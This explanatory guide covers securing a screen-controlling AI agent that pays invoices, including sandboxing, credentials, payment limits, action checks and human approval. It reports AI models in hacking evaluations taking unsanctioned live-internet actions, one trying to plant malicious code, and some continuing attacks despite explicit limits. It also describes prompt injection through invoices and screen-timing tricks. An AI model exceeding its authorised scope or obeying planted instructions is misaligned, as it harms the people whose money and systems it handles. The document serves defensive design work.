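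Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After further study, it also blamed the models for biased reasoning about whether their targets were real and for recklessness in pursuing the task. It still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

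Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of the three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The two companies may therefore be using "scenario" differently.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, published the other case in August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

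Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that internet access was a mistake in Anthropic's own case but a deliberate choice in AISI's. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, and it had also switched off the providers' cyber classifiers. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines, but the machines had an open connection to the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI ran the test without any network sandboxing. AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and will now require a justification each time it grants internet access.

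The agents in both incidents were probably command-line agents, since neither report mentions screenshots or mouse control and the tasks were hacking exercises, which generally involve typed commands. The incidents are still relevant to screen-controlling agents because, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude typically uses a command-line tool alongside the computer use tool. If the accounts office's agent needs only the screen, the office can leave out the command-line tool.

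The rates are a poor guide to the office's own risk, because nobody asks an invoice agent to break into anything, and Anthropic considers this kind of behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also says that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. However, a classifier that detects hacking might not flag an agent that uploads a spreadsheet to the wrong place.

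Simulations of the incidents suggest that written limits are unreliable. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident in simulation and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran a similar simulation of AISI's case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after they edited its summary of its earlier work to include an explicit instruction not to attack.

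Both experiments put the model in the middle of an attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that an operator would usually place such a limit in the system or user prompt. The percentages therefore don't transfer to an invoice agent. But if the office wrote "use only the supplier portal" in the agent's instructions and left the network open, it would be relying on the model to keep following that instruction through a morning of invoices.

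Operators may be tempted to open the network for the same reason AISI did, and grant full access because a task needs one download. The accounts office can instead install what the agent needs before making the snapshot, or allow only the site that supplies it.

An office and the firm that rents it a desktop could easily repeat Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular, each assuming that the other has blocked the internet. The office can check that the internet is blocked from inside the sandbox before the agent's first run. It should try to open an unlisted website by name, connect to an outside machine by its numeric address, and look up an unlisted name, then repeat the attempts with the proxy settings removed. Every attempt should fail, and those that reach the proxy or firewall should appear in its records. The office should repeat the test whenever it makes a new snapshot or the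 rental firm changes its network.

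## Accounts, passwords and permissions

Once the invoice agent has signed in to the payment program, it can make any payment its login permits, however well the office has isolated the machine and restricted the network. The program checks whether the account has permission, but not whether the clerk asked for the payment or the agent was following small print in a PDF.

### Where the harm takes place

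In a diverted payment, the agent types the fraudster's account number into a form on the virtual machine, the payment program writes the entry to the database on the office's server, and the bank sends the money. Only the typing happens inside the sandbox, so resetting the machine cannot undo the payment. Correcting the database would not bring the money back once the bank has sent it.

Passwords, like the API key, are safer outside the sandbox. But an attacker who steers the agent through a hidden instruction doesn't need the password, because the agent is already signed in.

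Operators can't depend on the model's training to limit what it does with the account either. Claude is trained to avoid transferring funds when it controls a customer's own desktop in Cowork, but Anthropic tells customers not to treat this training as a substitute for blocking access to sensitive apps. Such training would help the accounts office even less, because the agent's job there is to enter payments.

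### Whose account the agent uses

Letting the agent work in the clerk's own session is the quickest way to start, but it gives the agent all the clerk's access and puts the clerk's name on every entry the agent makes. If a €900 payment to a stranger turns up, the manager can't tell from the payment record whether the clerk or the agent entered it. The clerk could be blamed for the agent's mistake, or could falsely blame the agent for a payment the clerk made.

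In the preview version of Copilot Studio, an agent runs by default with the credentials of the person who built it. Microsoft warns that anyone using a shared agent can then act with its author's access on the machine. If a head of accounts built an invoice agent and shared it with a clerk, the clerk could use the head's access through it. The other setting uses the credentials of whoever is talking to the agent, which doesn't suit an agent that runs unattended overnight.

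The office can instead give the agent its own account. Microsoft Entra, the login system behind Windows 365 for Agents, has a type of user account for this, which an administrator permanently links to a single agent identity. According to Microsoft, the account cannot have a password or passkey. The agent signs in with a token, a piece of data that the login system issues as proof of identity. The account's permissions are typically close to a guest's, and administrators can extend them by adding the account to groups. Microsoft's *Agent authentication model* adds that an agent connected to its Cloud PC can open the company's other applications under the same identity without signing in again.

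A separate account lets the office give the agent fewer permissions than the clerk and switch it off without locking the clerk out. It also keeps the agent's actions separate from the clerk's in the records. Microsoft says administrators can trace a task from the person who requested it to the agent that carried it out.

A middle course is for the agent to act on behalf of a signed-in person. Microsoft explains that the token then represents the person but also identifies the agent. This helps with attribution, but the agent's access still comes from the person's permissions. This arrangement suits an assistant that reads its user's email, because a separate account that could open everyone's mailbox would be more dangerous than any one employee's. The invoice agent needs much less access than the clerk has, so a separate account suits it better. Anthropic leaves the general question open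 and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

### What an Entra account can and cannot enforce

Entra can check rules, which Microsoft calls Conditional Access policies, before it issues a token. For example, the office could require the agent to work from a Cloud PC that meets its security settings. schneider.im's *Microsoft Windows 365 for Agents* reports that this check for agent users arrived with the product's general release in June 2026. Administrators can also block all agent user accounts that Entra flags as at risk.

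Conditional Access policies in Microsoft Entra may not cover an agent even when an administrator assumes they do. Microsoft notes that a policy aimed at "all users" does not include agents' user accounts, and that a policy aimed at agent identities does not cover the user accounts linked to them. Conditional Access also does not apply when an agent reaches a service with an API key, because Entra issues no token for that access.

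An administrator can stop Entra from issuing new tokens to an agent, but a token the agent already holds may keep working. Graslie explains in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that Entra's access tokens last about an hour by default and that Entra rechecks its policies only when a program asks for a new token. Some services react to certain events almost immediately, but unless the office has tested its own applications, it should assume that a blocked agent may keep its access for up to an hour, which is long enough to enter many payments.

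The payment program probably doesn't use Entra tokens. A twenty-year-old desktop program is likely to have its own list of users and passwords, so blocking the agent in Entra wouldn't stop it from logging in to the program or end a session already open there. The office would also have to disable the agent's account in the program.

Microsoft also limits how powerful an agent's account can become. It says on one page that agents' user accounts cannot hold privileged administrator roles, but on another it says only that Entra blocks many high-privilege roles. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) supports the second description. Its tester found that administrators could still assign some privileged roles to agents, and that Entra blocked only 97 of the 1,041 application permissions tested. Most of the remaining 944 were not especially dangerous, but the tester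 put six from Microsoft's main programming interface in the most serious category. Administrators therefore cannot rely on Entra's built-in blocks to enforce least privilege.

As Microsoft advertises, these agent identities have no passwords of their own to steal or phish, but their credentials are kept on a shared template from which administrators create agents. Compass Security warns that someone who obtains a template's credentials may be able to act as every agent made from it. A company with many agents could limit the damage by using a separate template for agents that handle money.

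### Four ways to sign in

The supplier portal and the payment program still need their own logins. The main sign-in methods differ in how well they protect those credentials.

| Method | Does the secret reach the model or a screenshot? | What an attacker who steers the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | It reaches the model, and a screenshot if the program displays it | Use the open session, and take the password to use elsewhere until the office changes it |
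| Password store that fills the field | It stays out of the model's input unless a screenshot shows it | Use the open session; sign in again if the store fills the field automatically |
| Person takes over for the login | No, if screenshots stop until the person has finished | Use the open session until it ends |
| Short-lived session token | Normally no | Use the open session within the token's permissions until it expires |

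If the password is in the prompt, it will also appear in the model's request to type it, so logs can leak it too. Anthropic recommends logging all actions, and its sample code records each action's parameters, which for a typing action would include the password in plain text. Password fields usually show dots, but if the agent types the password into the username field by mistake, the next screenshot will show it. Hidden instructions could also make the agent put the password in a payment's reference line.

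With a password store, code outside the model fills in the password. Browser Use, a library for browser agents, gives the model a placeholder such as x_pass and inserts the real password into the form after the model has replied. The code should check where it is inserting the password. Otherwise, hidden instructions could make the model enter the placeholder in a search box, and the next screenshot would show the real password. Copilot Studio links each stored password to a named website or desktop program.

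Screenshots can still expose passwords. Amazon recommends against giving passwords to its browser agent, and its *Nova Act* warns that even a password entered by the developer's code could end up in a screenshot if it is visible on the page. Browser Use advises developers to turn off the model's vision to prevent such leaks, but a screen-controlling agent needs screenshots. The agent's loop can instead stop taking screenshots while the code fills in the form.

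Microsoft says that Copilot Studio encrypts stored credentials and never exposes them to the AI model. Its example is an agent that signs in to a vendor portal and a desktop business program every night, which is close to what the accounts office needs. The preview documentation says the feature supports most ordinary Windows programs but might not support Java programs or those used through Citrix, which shows a program running on another computer. The office should test its payment program before planning any overnight runs.

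A person can also take over for the login. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how the agent pauses at a login page and asks the user to take control of the browser, and how OpenAI captures no screenshots until the user hands control back. In August 2026, OpenAI also introduced a secure form for its cloud browser. Notebookcheck reports that the user types the username, password and any two-factor code into the form, which sends them directly to the remote browser. Before the form appears, a separate model checks the page for signs of phishing.

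These are OpenAI's consumer products, so an operator with its own agent loop would have to build the pause into it. A takeover works well if the portal sends a code to the clerk's phone, but someone has to be there. If the clerk signs in at five in the afternoon so that the agent can work through the night, the session has to stay open for hours with nobody watching.

With session tokens, operators don't have to give the agent a reusable password. In Cowork, Anthropic gives the virtual machine a token that has reduced permissions and can be revoked separately from the user's own. In Windows 365 for Agents, Microsoft ties each token to its device, so a thief cannot use a copied token on another computer. An attacker could still misuse the token on the original machine by steering the agent. Microsoft destroys the tokens when the session ends, but the attacker may already have made payments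 by then.

### Anthropic's two instructions about passwords

Anthropic advises developers to avoid giving the model access to sensitive data such as login information. Later on the same page, it tells them to put the username and password in the prompt, inside tags named robot_credentials, if the model needs to log in.

The two instructions are a general rule and an exception to it. The warning appears under security considerations, while the instruction about tags is among the tips for getting good results from the model. Alongside that tip, Anthropic cautions that using the agent in applications that require a login increases the risk of harm from prompt injection. The tags help the model find the login details but don't encrypt or hide them.

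The accounts office should first look for a sign-in method that keeps the password away from the model. If none works with the payment program, the office can put a password in the prompt if the login belongs only to the agent and has few permissions. The clerk's password should never go in the prompt. If the agent's password leaks, an attacker would gain only the agent's access, and the office could change the password without disrupting anyone else's work.

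### Roles and limits inside the payment program

However the agent signs in, its permissions inside the application determine what it can do. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. The invoice agent can have read-only access to the supplier portal, but not to the payment program.

Accounting departments already have rules for employees who might make mistakes or steal, and some of these rules work just as well for an agent. The most useful is to separate entering a payment from releasing it. The agent's account can enter a payment, but the bank receives nothing until someone with a different account releases it. The separation fails if the agent can get into the second account, for instance because its owner once saved the password on the agent's machine.

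Another useful rule is to let the agent pay only suppliers already on file, with the program taking the bank details from the supplier's record. A false account number on an invoice would then not affect the payment. The agent could report that the numbers differ, and a person could phone the supplier before changing the record. This would stop most diverted payments, but not fake invoices from a fraudster already on the supplier list or inflated payments to a real supplier.

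Old desktop programs may not support any of this. Some have a single role that can enter payments, release them, edit suppliers and delete records. If the accounts office's program is like that, it has a few options:

- The agent could prepare a list of payments in a separate file, which the clerk checks and imports. The agent would then need no login to the payment program.
- If the program only prepares payment orders and a person sends them through the bank's website, the office can have the bank require that person's approval. The agent would have no bank login.
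- The office could connect the agent's copy of the program only to a separate bank account and put in no more than a day's money. This would cap what the agent could pay out, but would not stop it from changing a supplier's bank details and misdirecting a payment that the clerk makes later.

Even a program with separate roles may enforce them only on its own screens. Some older programs connect to the database with one powerful password, stored on each computer, and hide the buttons a user isn't supposed to press. A script that found this password could write a payment directly into the database, and the network rules would allow it because the agent's machine needs that connection. The office should ask the program's supplier whether the database itself enforces the roles. If it doesn't, the agent should not be able to run scripts on that machine.

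### The invoice agent's account

Assuming the payment program supports separate roles and limits, the office could set up the agent's access like this:

| System | Allowed | Blocked | Sign-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows machine | Run the payment program, browser and PDF reader | Install software, open staff email or shared drives | The agent's own Windows account |
| Invoice folder | Read the day's copies | Change or delete files | The same account |
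| Supplier portal | View orders and deliveries | Change orders or account details, send messages | The agent's own login, filled from a password store |
| Payment program | Search past payments and enter new ones for suppliers on file, within limits | Release payments, add suppliers, change bank details or its own permissions | The agent's own login, filled from a password store |
| Bank | Nothing | Everything | No login |

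To set the limits, the office needs to know its normal spending. Suppose it handles 1,000 invoices a month, averaging €800 each, over 21 working days. That is about 48 payments and €38,000 a day. The office could allow the agent 60 payments a day, with a maximum of €5,000 each and €60,000 in total, and leave larger invoices to the clerk. Suppose also that its bank account holds €400,000 and has no overdraft.

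The most the office can lose in a day is the smallest of three amounts: the number of payments allowed multiplied by the maximum for each, the daily total, and the bank balance. With all the limits in place, these are €300,000, €60,000 and €400,000, so the largest possible loss is €60,000. Removing limits changes the result:

| Limits in force | Largest loss in a day |
|---|---|
| None | €400,000, the whole balance |
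| €5,000 per payment | €400,000, because 80 payments would empty the account |
| €5,000 per payment and 60 payments a day | €300,000 |
| €5,000 per payment, 60 payments and €60,000 a day | €60,000 |

A limit on each payment provides little protection by itself, because an attacker can split a large sum. A fraudster who wanted €40,000 could have the agent enter eight payments of €5,000. The daily limit provides most of the protection in this example, and the agent could reach it with only 12 payments.

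The loss reaches €60,000 only if the clerk releases everything the agent enters. If the clerk catches every bad payment, the loss is zero. Separating entry from release therefore makes a large loss less likely but does not lower the maximum.

The calculation also covers only one day. If the limit resets at midnight, an agent working overnight could lose €60,000 just before midnight and another €60,000 just after. If nobody notices for three days, the maximum is €180,000. A limit over any 24-hour period would prevent the double loss around midnight, and a weekly limit would help contain losses that go unnoticed for days.

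The payment program or the bank has to enforce these limits. If they appear only in the agent's instructions, the largest possible loss is still €400,000. The calculation leaves out harm that payment limits can't prevent, such as a leak of suppliers' bank details.

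## Checking actions and asking for human approval

A daily payment limit caps what the accounts office can lose, but the agent can still enter wrong payments below that limit. To catch them, the office can add an action check to its agent loop. The check is code outside the model that runs a requested action, refuses it, or holds it until a person agrees. Screen control makes actions harder to check because a click request gives only a position on the screen, such as (512, 742), whereas a request to delete a file includes the file's name.

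### Finding out what a click will do

Checking only a click's coordinates provides little protection. Anthropic gives developers a short sample for testing whether an action is "safe and valid", but for a click it tests only whether the point is on the screen, so a click on "Pay now" would pass.

A useful check identifies what is at the screen coordinates the agent has chosen. In a browser, the operator's code can look up the page element at those coordinates and read its label and the page's address. On Windows, it can query the accessibility interface, which might return a button named "Save". The check then compares the result with a list of permitted controls.

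OpenAI publishes a small example of this. The model sees a fictional parcel-pickup page and has to open "Show pickup details" to find the locker number. The driver, OpenAI's name for the code that carries out the actions, works roughly like this:

```
allowed(action):
    if action is a screenshot: yes
    if action is not a plain left click: no
    box = where "Show pickup details" is on the page now
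    yes if the click falls inside box, otherwise no

click(action):
    if not allowed(action): stop with an error
    click at the requested point

any other action: stop with an error
```

The loop calls `allowed` when the request arrives, and `click` calls it again just before clicking, because the page may have moved in the meantime. The script checks that the details are open before it reports success.

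The driver allows one harmless click and blocks everything else, so it doesn't have to identify dangerous clicks. An invoice agent has to use more controls, perhaps 20 across its screens, but the office can list them in the same way. OpenAI's second example, a visitor badge form, also checks what the model types and accepts only the name "Mira". The office could use the same kind of check to allow only invoice numbers in the reference line.

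The parcel driver finds the rectangle that the control occupies but doesn't check whether something covers it, so a click on a pop-up in front of the control would pass. OpenAI's page is fixed and cannot load anything, so no pop-up can appear there. On a live site, the check should look up the topmost element at the click point.

Labels can also mislead, because the page's author chooses them. A hostile site could label a payment button "Show details". Element checks are therefore more reliable in the office's own payment program than on an unfamiliar site, and the office still needs its list of permitted sites.

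The payment program may also be difficult to check, because some old desktop programs draw their own buttons and give the accessibility interface no names for them. The office could compare the area around the click with stored pictures of permitted buttons, or use text recognition to read the label. Both methods may fail when the screen resolution or the program version changes. If the check cannot identify the target, it should block the click.

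Google's newer Gemini models attach a short explanation to each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." The explanation is useful in a log, but the action check should not rely on it, because a hijacked model could label a fraudulent payment as a search.

### When the screen changes after the screenshot

The model may take several seconds to reply, and in that time a pop-up can appear or a list can move. Security researchers call this kind of flaw TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". An attacker who controls part of the screen can time such a change.

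*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes taking a new screenshot immediately before each click and cancelling the click if the screen has changed suspiciously. The difficulty is deciding which changes are suspicious:

- Comparing the whole screen catches a large pop-up but also reacts to small animations.
- Comparing only the area around the click avoids most false alarms but misses changes elsewhere.
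- Comparing the list of open windows finds new windows but misses one that was already open and hidden.

The paper concludes that no single comparison is enough, so an operator would have to combine them.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a browser check that looks for changes in the page's structure and layout just before each action, then pauses and notifies the user if it finds any that matter. It also covers changes to data, which are particularly dangerous for payments because the account number may change while the "Save" button below it stays where it was. Before the invoice agent saves a payment, the check should therefore reread the supplier, account number and amount, as well as the button.

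Even then, a tiny gap remains between the last check and the click. Human approval makes the gap much longer because the clerk may not answer for some time, so the check has to run again after the clerk approves.

### Keys, typing and batches

An agent can often submit a form by pressing Enter instead of clicking. A key press has no coordinates, so the check must find out which control has keyboard focus. Google's typing action has an option to press Enter after the text, so a rule that treats all typing as harmless could let a payment through. Anthropic's click action can omit the coordinates, in which case the click lands wherever the pointer already is.

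Checks can miss a risky action more easily when one reply contains a batch of actions. For example, a reply might include clicking in a payment form's amount field, typing 800 and pressing Enter. If the operator checks only the first action, the payment will pass as a harmless click. Anthropic advises operators who ask for human confirmation to check before each action runs, because a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn. OpenAI tells developers to stop before the first action that needs confirmation.

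If the clerk refuses the Enter key press, the loop must report to the model that the click and the typing happened but the key press did not. Otherwise the model might continue as if it had saved the payment. If the loop cannot handle this, the operator can set an option that limits Claude to one action per turn, though this requires more calls to the model.

Asking for approval just before the agent clicks "Submit" can also be too late, because a webpage can send text to its owner as it is typed. OpenAI therefore treats typing sensitive data into a form, or opening a web address that contains it, as transmitting the data. It wants confirmation before the typing starts, unless the user has already approved that specific use of the data. The request should state what data the agent will share, who will receive it and why.

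The payment program sends nothing to an outside website, so the office can reasonably let the agent fill in the form and hold it before it clicks "Save". On the supplier portal, the check should stop the agent from typing a bank account number into any field.

### Scripts the model writes

A single script can perform hundreds of actions, so checking once per request is far from enough. OpenAI's sample program prints each script and runs it only if a person types "yes". OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and warns that removing the confirmation prompt does not create rules for individual actions.

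The prompt would not help the accounts office much anyway, because the clerk would have to read Python to understand it. Even programmers can miss what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The request looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises whatever code the file contains.

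OpenAI advises enforcing the rules in the functions the script can call and in the runtime, the environment that runs the script. The office could write a function called `enter_payment` that takes an invoice number. The function would look up the supplier and amount in the office's records, apply the limits, wait for approval if necessary, and then operate the payment program itself. Even if a script called the function 50 times in a loop, every call would go through the same checks.

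This works only if the script has no other way to control the mouse. OpenAI's Python sample gives scripts PyAutoGUI, which can click anywhere, so a script could bypass `enter_payment` and click "Save" directly. The office would have to run `enter_payment` in a separate program outside the sandbox, give only that program control of the desktop, and let the script send it requests.

### Removing actions the task does not need

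An operator can also offer the model fewer actions. Anthropic's tool has 17, all on by default, and operators can switch off each one individually. An agent that handles invoices could probably manage with seven: taking a screenshot, enlarging part of it, left-clicking, typing, pressing keys, scrolling and waiting. Google lets operators exclude actions by name, including the one that opens any web address. It also shows how to add a custom action that lets the model hand control back to the user.

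The operator's code should still refuse an excluded action if the model requests it. Excluding actions gives only modest protection, because an agent can make a payment with just left clicks and typing. Key combinations also need their own list, because on Windows, pressing the Windows key and R together opens a box that can start almost any program.

When there are few choices, the operator can have the model pick from a list instead of clicking freely. OpenAI offers a separate service called Decisions for applications in which every permitted action is fully defined in advance. The model picks one option, and the application approves and performs it. The office could use Decisions to sort each invoice into "pay", "query" or "hold" and leave the rest to ordinary code, though that code would also have to operate the old payment program.

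### Flags from the provider

Google's safety system puts its verdict (allow, confirm or block) in the `safety_decision` field of the model's request, next to the coordinates. If the verdict is to confirm and the end user approves the action, the operator's program performs it and adds a `safety_acknowledgement` to the result it sends back.

All of this depends on the operator's code reading the field. The function in Google's step-by-step example reads the coordinates and clicks without checking for a flag. Google adds that check later, in the safety section. A developer who copied the loop without adding the check would run flagged clicks like any others.

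Google's seven safety categories also cover opening accounts, changing or deleting files, and privacy prompts such as cookie banners. The accounts office may want to switch off the financial transactions category, because it could flag every payment the agent makes. The office would then have only its own check to catch an unexpected payment. A better option is to combine the flag with the approval the office already asks for, so that the clerk answers one question instead of two.

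OpenAI's pending safety checks reach the operator in much the same way, but Anthropic's injection scanning acts on the model. If the model then asks about a suspicious instruction, the question presumably reaches the operator as ordinary text. Anthropic's sample loop treats a reply without a requested action as the end of the task. An unattended invoice agent could therefore stop at invoice 12 with a question about a suspicious PDF, and the loop would record the batch as finished.

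### Which actions need a person

OpenAI sorts risky actions into three levels. The user must take over for some, such as the last step of changing a password or getting past a browser's security warning. For others, the agent must ask for approval immediately before each action. For the rest, permission in the user's original request is enough.

Google has no such levels. Its position comes from the safety categories and from sample instructions that developers can give the model. The two companies compare as follows:

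| Action | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Moving money | Ask each time | Ask before the final click |
| Sending a message | Ask each time | Ask before sending |
| Logging in | Prior permission is enough if the user asked to visit the site | Ask |
| Solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out | Ask each time | Never solve it; ask the user |
| Uploading a file | Prior permission is enough | Ask before sending files to a third party |
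| Typing payment details into a web form | Ask before typing, unless the user approved that use | Fill in the form, then ask |
| Cookie banner | Not listed | User takes over |

The companies agree on payments and messages, which matter most to the accounts office. OpenAI's rule on logins suits the office better, because asking someone to approve every login would prevent overnight work, and the office's code can limit logins to the portal and the payment program.

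Google's stricter rule on CAPTCHAs seems wiser, because site owners use CAPTCHAs to keep out programs like these agents. But Google's wording is muddled, because it tells the model never to attempt a CAPTCHA and then to ask the user to confirm before attempting one.

Much of this guidance is text for the model, and a hijacked model may ignore it. OpenAI says such instructions complement controls in the operator's code but do not replace them. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to count only what the user typed as permission and to treat pasted text as possibly malicious. That rule would have been right for Anthropic's phishing exercise, but most programs cannot tell pasted text from typed text because they receive both in the same form.

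### What Anthropic's approval figures show

The best-known figures on approval come from Claude Code, where the user sees a prompt before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts, and concluded that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, an effect called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%.

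If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

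The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic checker that it was about to turn on by default. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were presumably just as low at the start of the session.

Anthropic tried two ways of asking users for permission less often. The first was a sandbox in which Claude Code could work without permission, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. That figure does not show that people judged the remaining prompts any better. The accounts office would gain less from a sandbox, because its riskiest step is a payment, and a sandbox can't make it safe to skip approval for that.

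The second was the automatic checker, called auto mode, which uses another AI model to decide whether each risky command may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, or about nine, in which the agent went beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a separate set of 10,000.

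In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Likewise, telling the invoice agent to "get these paid today" does not authorise it to add a new supplier.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It allowed only six that the testers refused. Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode's checker.

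These figures transfer poorly to screen control. The users were mostly programmers reading text commands, whose effects are usually clear from the text. Auto mode also withholds tool results from its checker so that hostile text in them cannot influence the decision. In screen control, those results are the screenshots, so a checker built the same way would receive "left click at (512, 742)" with no picture. The operator would first have to look up the element at those coordinates and supply its label.

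Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, some of them in a browser operated through screenshots. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence that the checker works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which suggests that a checker can stop many attacks that would otherwise succeed. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

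### Studies of people supervising agents

Few studies have observed people supervising screen-controlling agents, and those studies are small. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined the running record that such agents show their users. The record was long and slow to read, and participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers designed a new interface and tested it with 12 people, who found errors faster. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right. A tidier display could therefore help an accounts clerk find errors faster but also make the clerk more willing to trust a bad payment.

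*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people supervise OpenAI's Operator by watching recordings of it using websites with manipulative designs. Letting the video play counted as approval. This setup can test whether people notice a problem, but not whether they would still notice it after reviewing dozens of payments in a working day.

The protection human approval provides can depend heavily on how attentive the supervisor is. In a test by Liao and colleagues, attacks on Operator succeeded about four times as often with an inattentive supervisor as with a perfectly attentive one. They simulated both supervisors, so the success rate with a real supervisor could fall anywhere between the two.

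Research on other kinds of agents has produced similar findings. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors without any visible sign. Participants who missed these errors were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the error but misread it.

The timing of approval also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming at points during a task, instead of only at the end, cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The result concerns speed and convenience, not attacks, but it suggests that an office can spread out approvals without constantly interrupting people or leaving one large approval for the end of the day.

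### Fifty payments instead of 2,000 actions

Suppose the invoice agent enters 50 payments a day and needs 40 actions for each, or 2,000 actions in total. The clerk has 100 minutes a day for approvals.

| | Approving every action | Approving every payment |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 2,000 | 50 |
| Time for each | 3 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Typical question | May the agent click "Save"? | May the office pay this supplier €800 into this account? |
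| Chance to spot a false account number | One typing action among 2,000 | Two numbers side by side |

Approving each finished payment would probably catch more fraud than approving every action, even though it sounds less strict. Each of the 40 actions in a diverted payment can look normal, and only the finished payment shows that the money is going to the wrong account. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500, but it uses modelling, not tests on people.

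Claude Code users also seem to engage more with larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. This is only weak evidence, because plans may need more changes for reasons unrelated to safety.

What the clerk sees matters as much as how often the office asks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. For a payment, the clerk needs at least the following:

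| What the clerk sees | Where it comes from | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and account number the bank will use | The saved entry in the payment program | A diverted payment |
| Account number on the invoice, marked if it differs | The original PDF | A forged invoice or a change of bank |
| Amount paid, amount ordered and delivery status | The saved entry and the supplier portal | An inflated or early payment |
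| Earlier payments with the same invoice number | The payment program | A double payment |
| Reference line | The saved entry | Leaked information |
| What happens next, for example that the money leaves today | The office's own text | How costly a mistake would be |

Ordinary code should collect these items directly from their sources. If the agent wrote the summary, a hijacked agent could show the clerk the correct account number and enter a different one. The approval should apply only to the exact entry the clerk saw, and any later change should cancel it. The simplest way to enforce this is for the clerk to release the payment under a separate user account in the payment program, if the program allows it. The agent can then work overnight and leave its entries for the clerk to approve in the morning.

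OpenAI allows an agent to group several risky actions into one confirmation if they are imminent and well defined. The clerk could therefore review ten payments at a time, but each payment should have its own approval button. If a single "approve all" button covered 50 payments, the clerk might look closely at only the first few.

Even 50 decisions a day may be too many for one person to make well. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already seen 50 prompts refused only 5% of dangerous commands. Payment approvals are slower and more meaningful than command prompts, so the clerk may do much better, but the office should measure how well the clerk does.

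*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals with serious errors and blocking them before they take effect. The office could add a few payments with a wrong account number each month, make sure none can reach the bank, and count how many the clerk catches. If the clerk misses half of them, the office cannot rely on the clerk to stop a real fraud.

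*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often as they tire, moving them between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. In the accounts office, two clerks could take turns handling approvals, and each could enter some invoices by hand to stay familiar with normal ones.

The office can also reduce the number of decisions the clerk has to make. Code is better than a tired clerk at comparing two long account numbers, so the check could compare every payment with the supplier's record, the order and earlier payments. If 45 of the 50 match on every point, the clerk could spend most of the 100 minutes on the other five, including phoning those suppliers on the number on file rather than the one on the invoice.

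## Monitoring, records and stopping the agent

Some wrong payments will get past both the action check and the clerk. To find them and work out how they happened, the accounts office needs a record of what the agent did, written by code that the agent cannot change.

### A record of one payment

Anthropic's sample code logs each action's type, parameters and result. For a click, the result is only the text "clicked at (512, 742)", whatever the application did in response. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio records the action type, coordinates, time, user context and a screenshot for every step. For the whole run, it records the instruction, the machine, the credentials used and how often the agent called in a person.

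Neither list covers what the operator's own check decided, or whether the payment now exists in the payment program. The operator has to add both. For one click on "Save", the office's record could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Invoice 2291 from Delta Office Supplies, number 23 of 50 in the batch |
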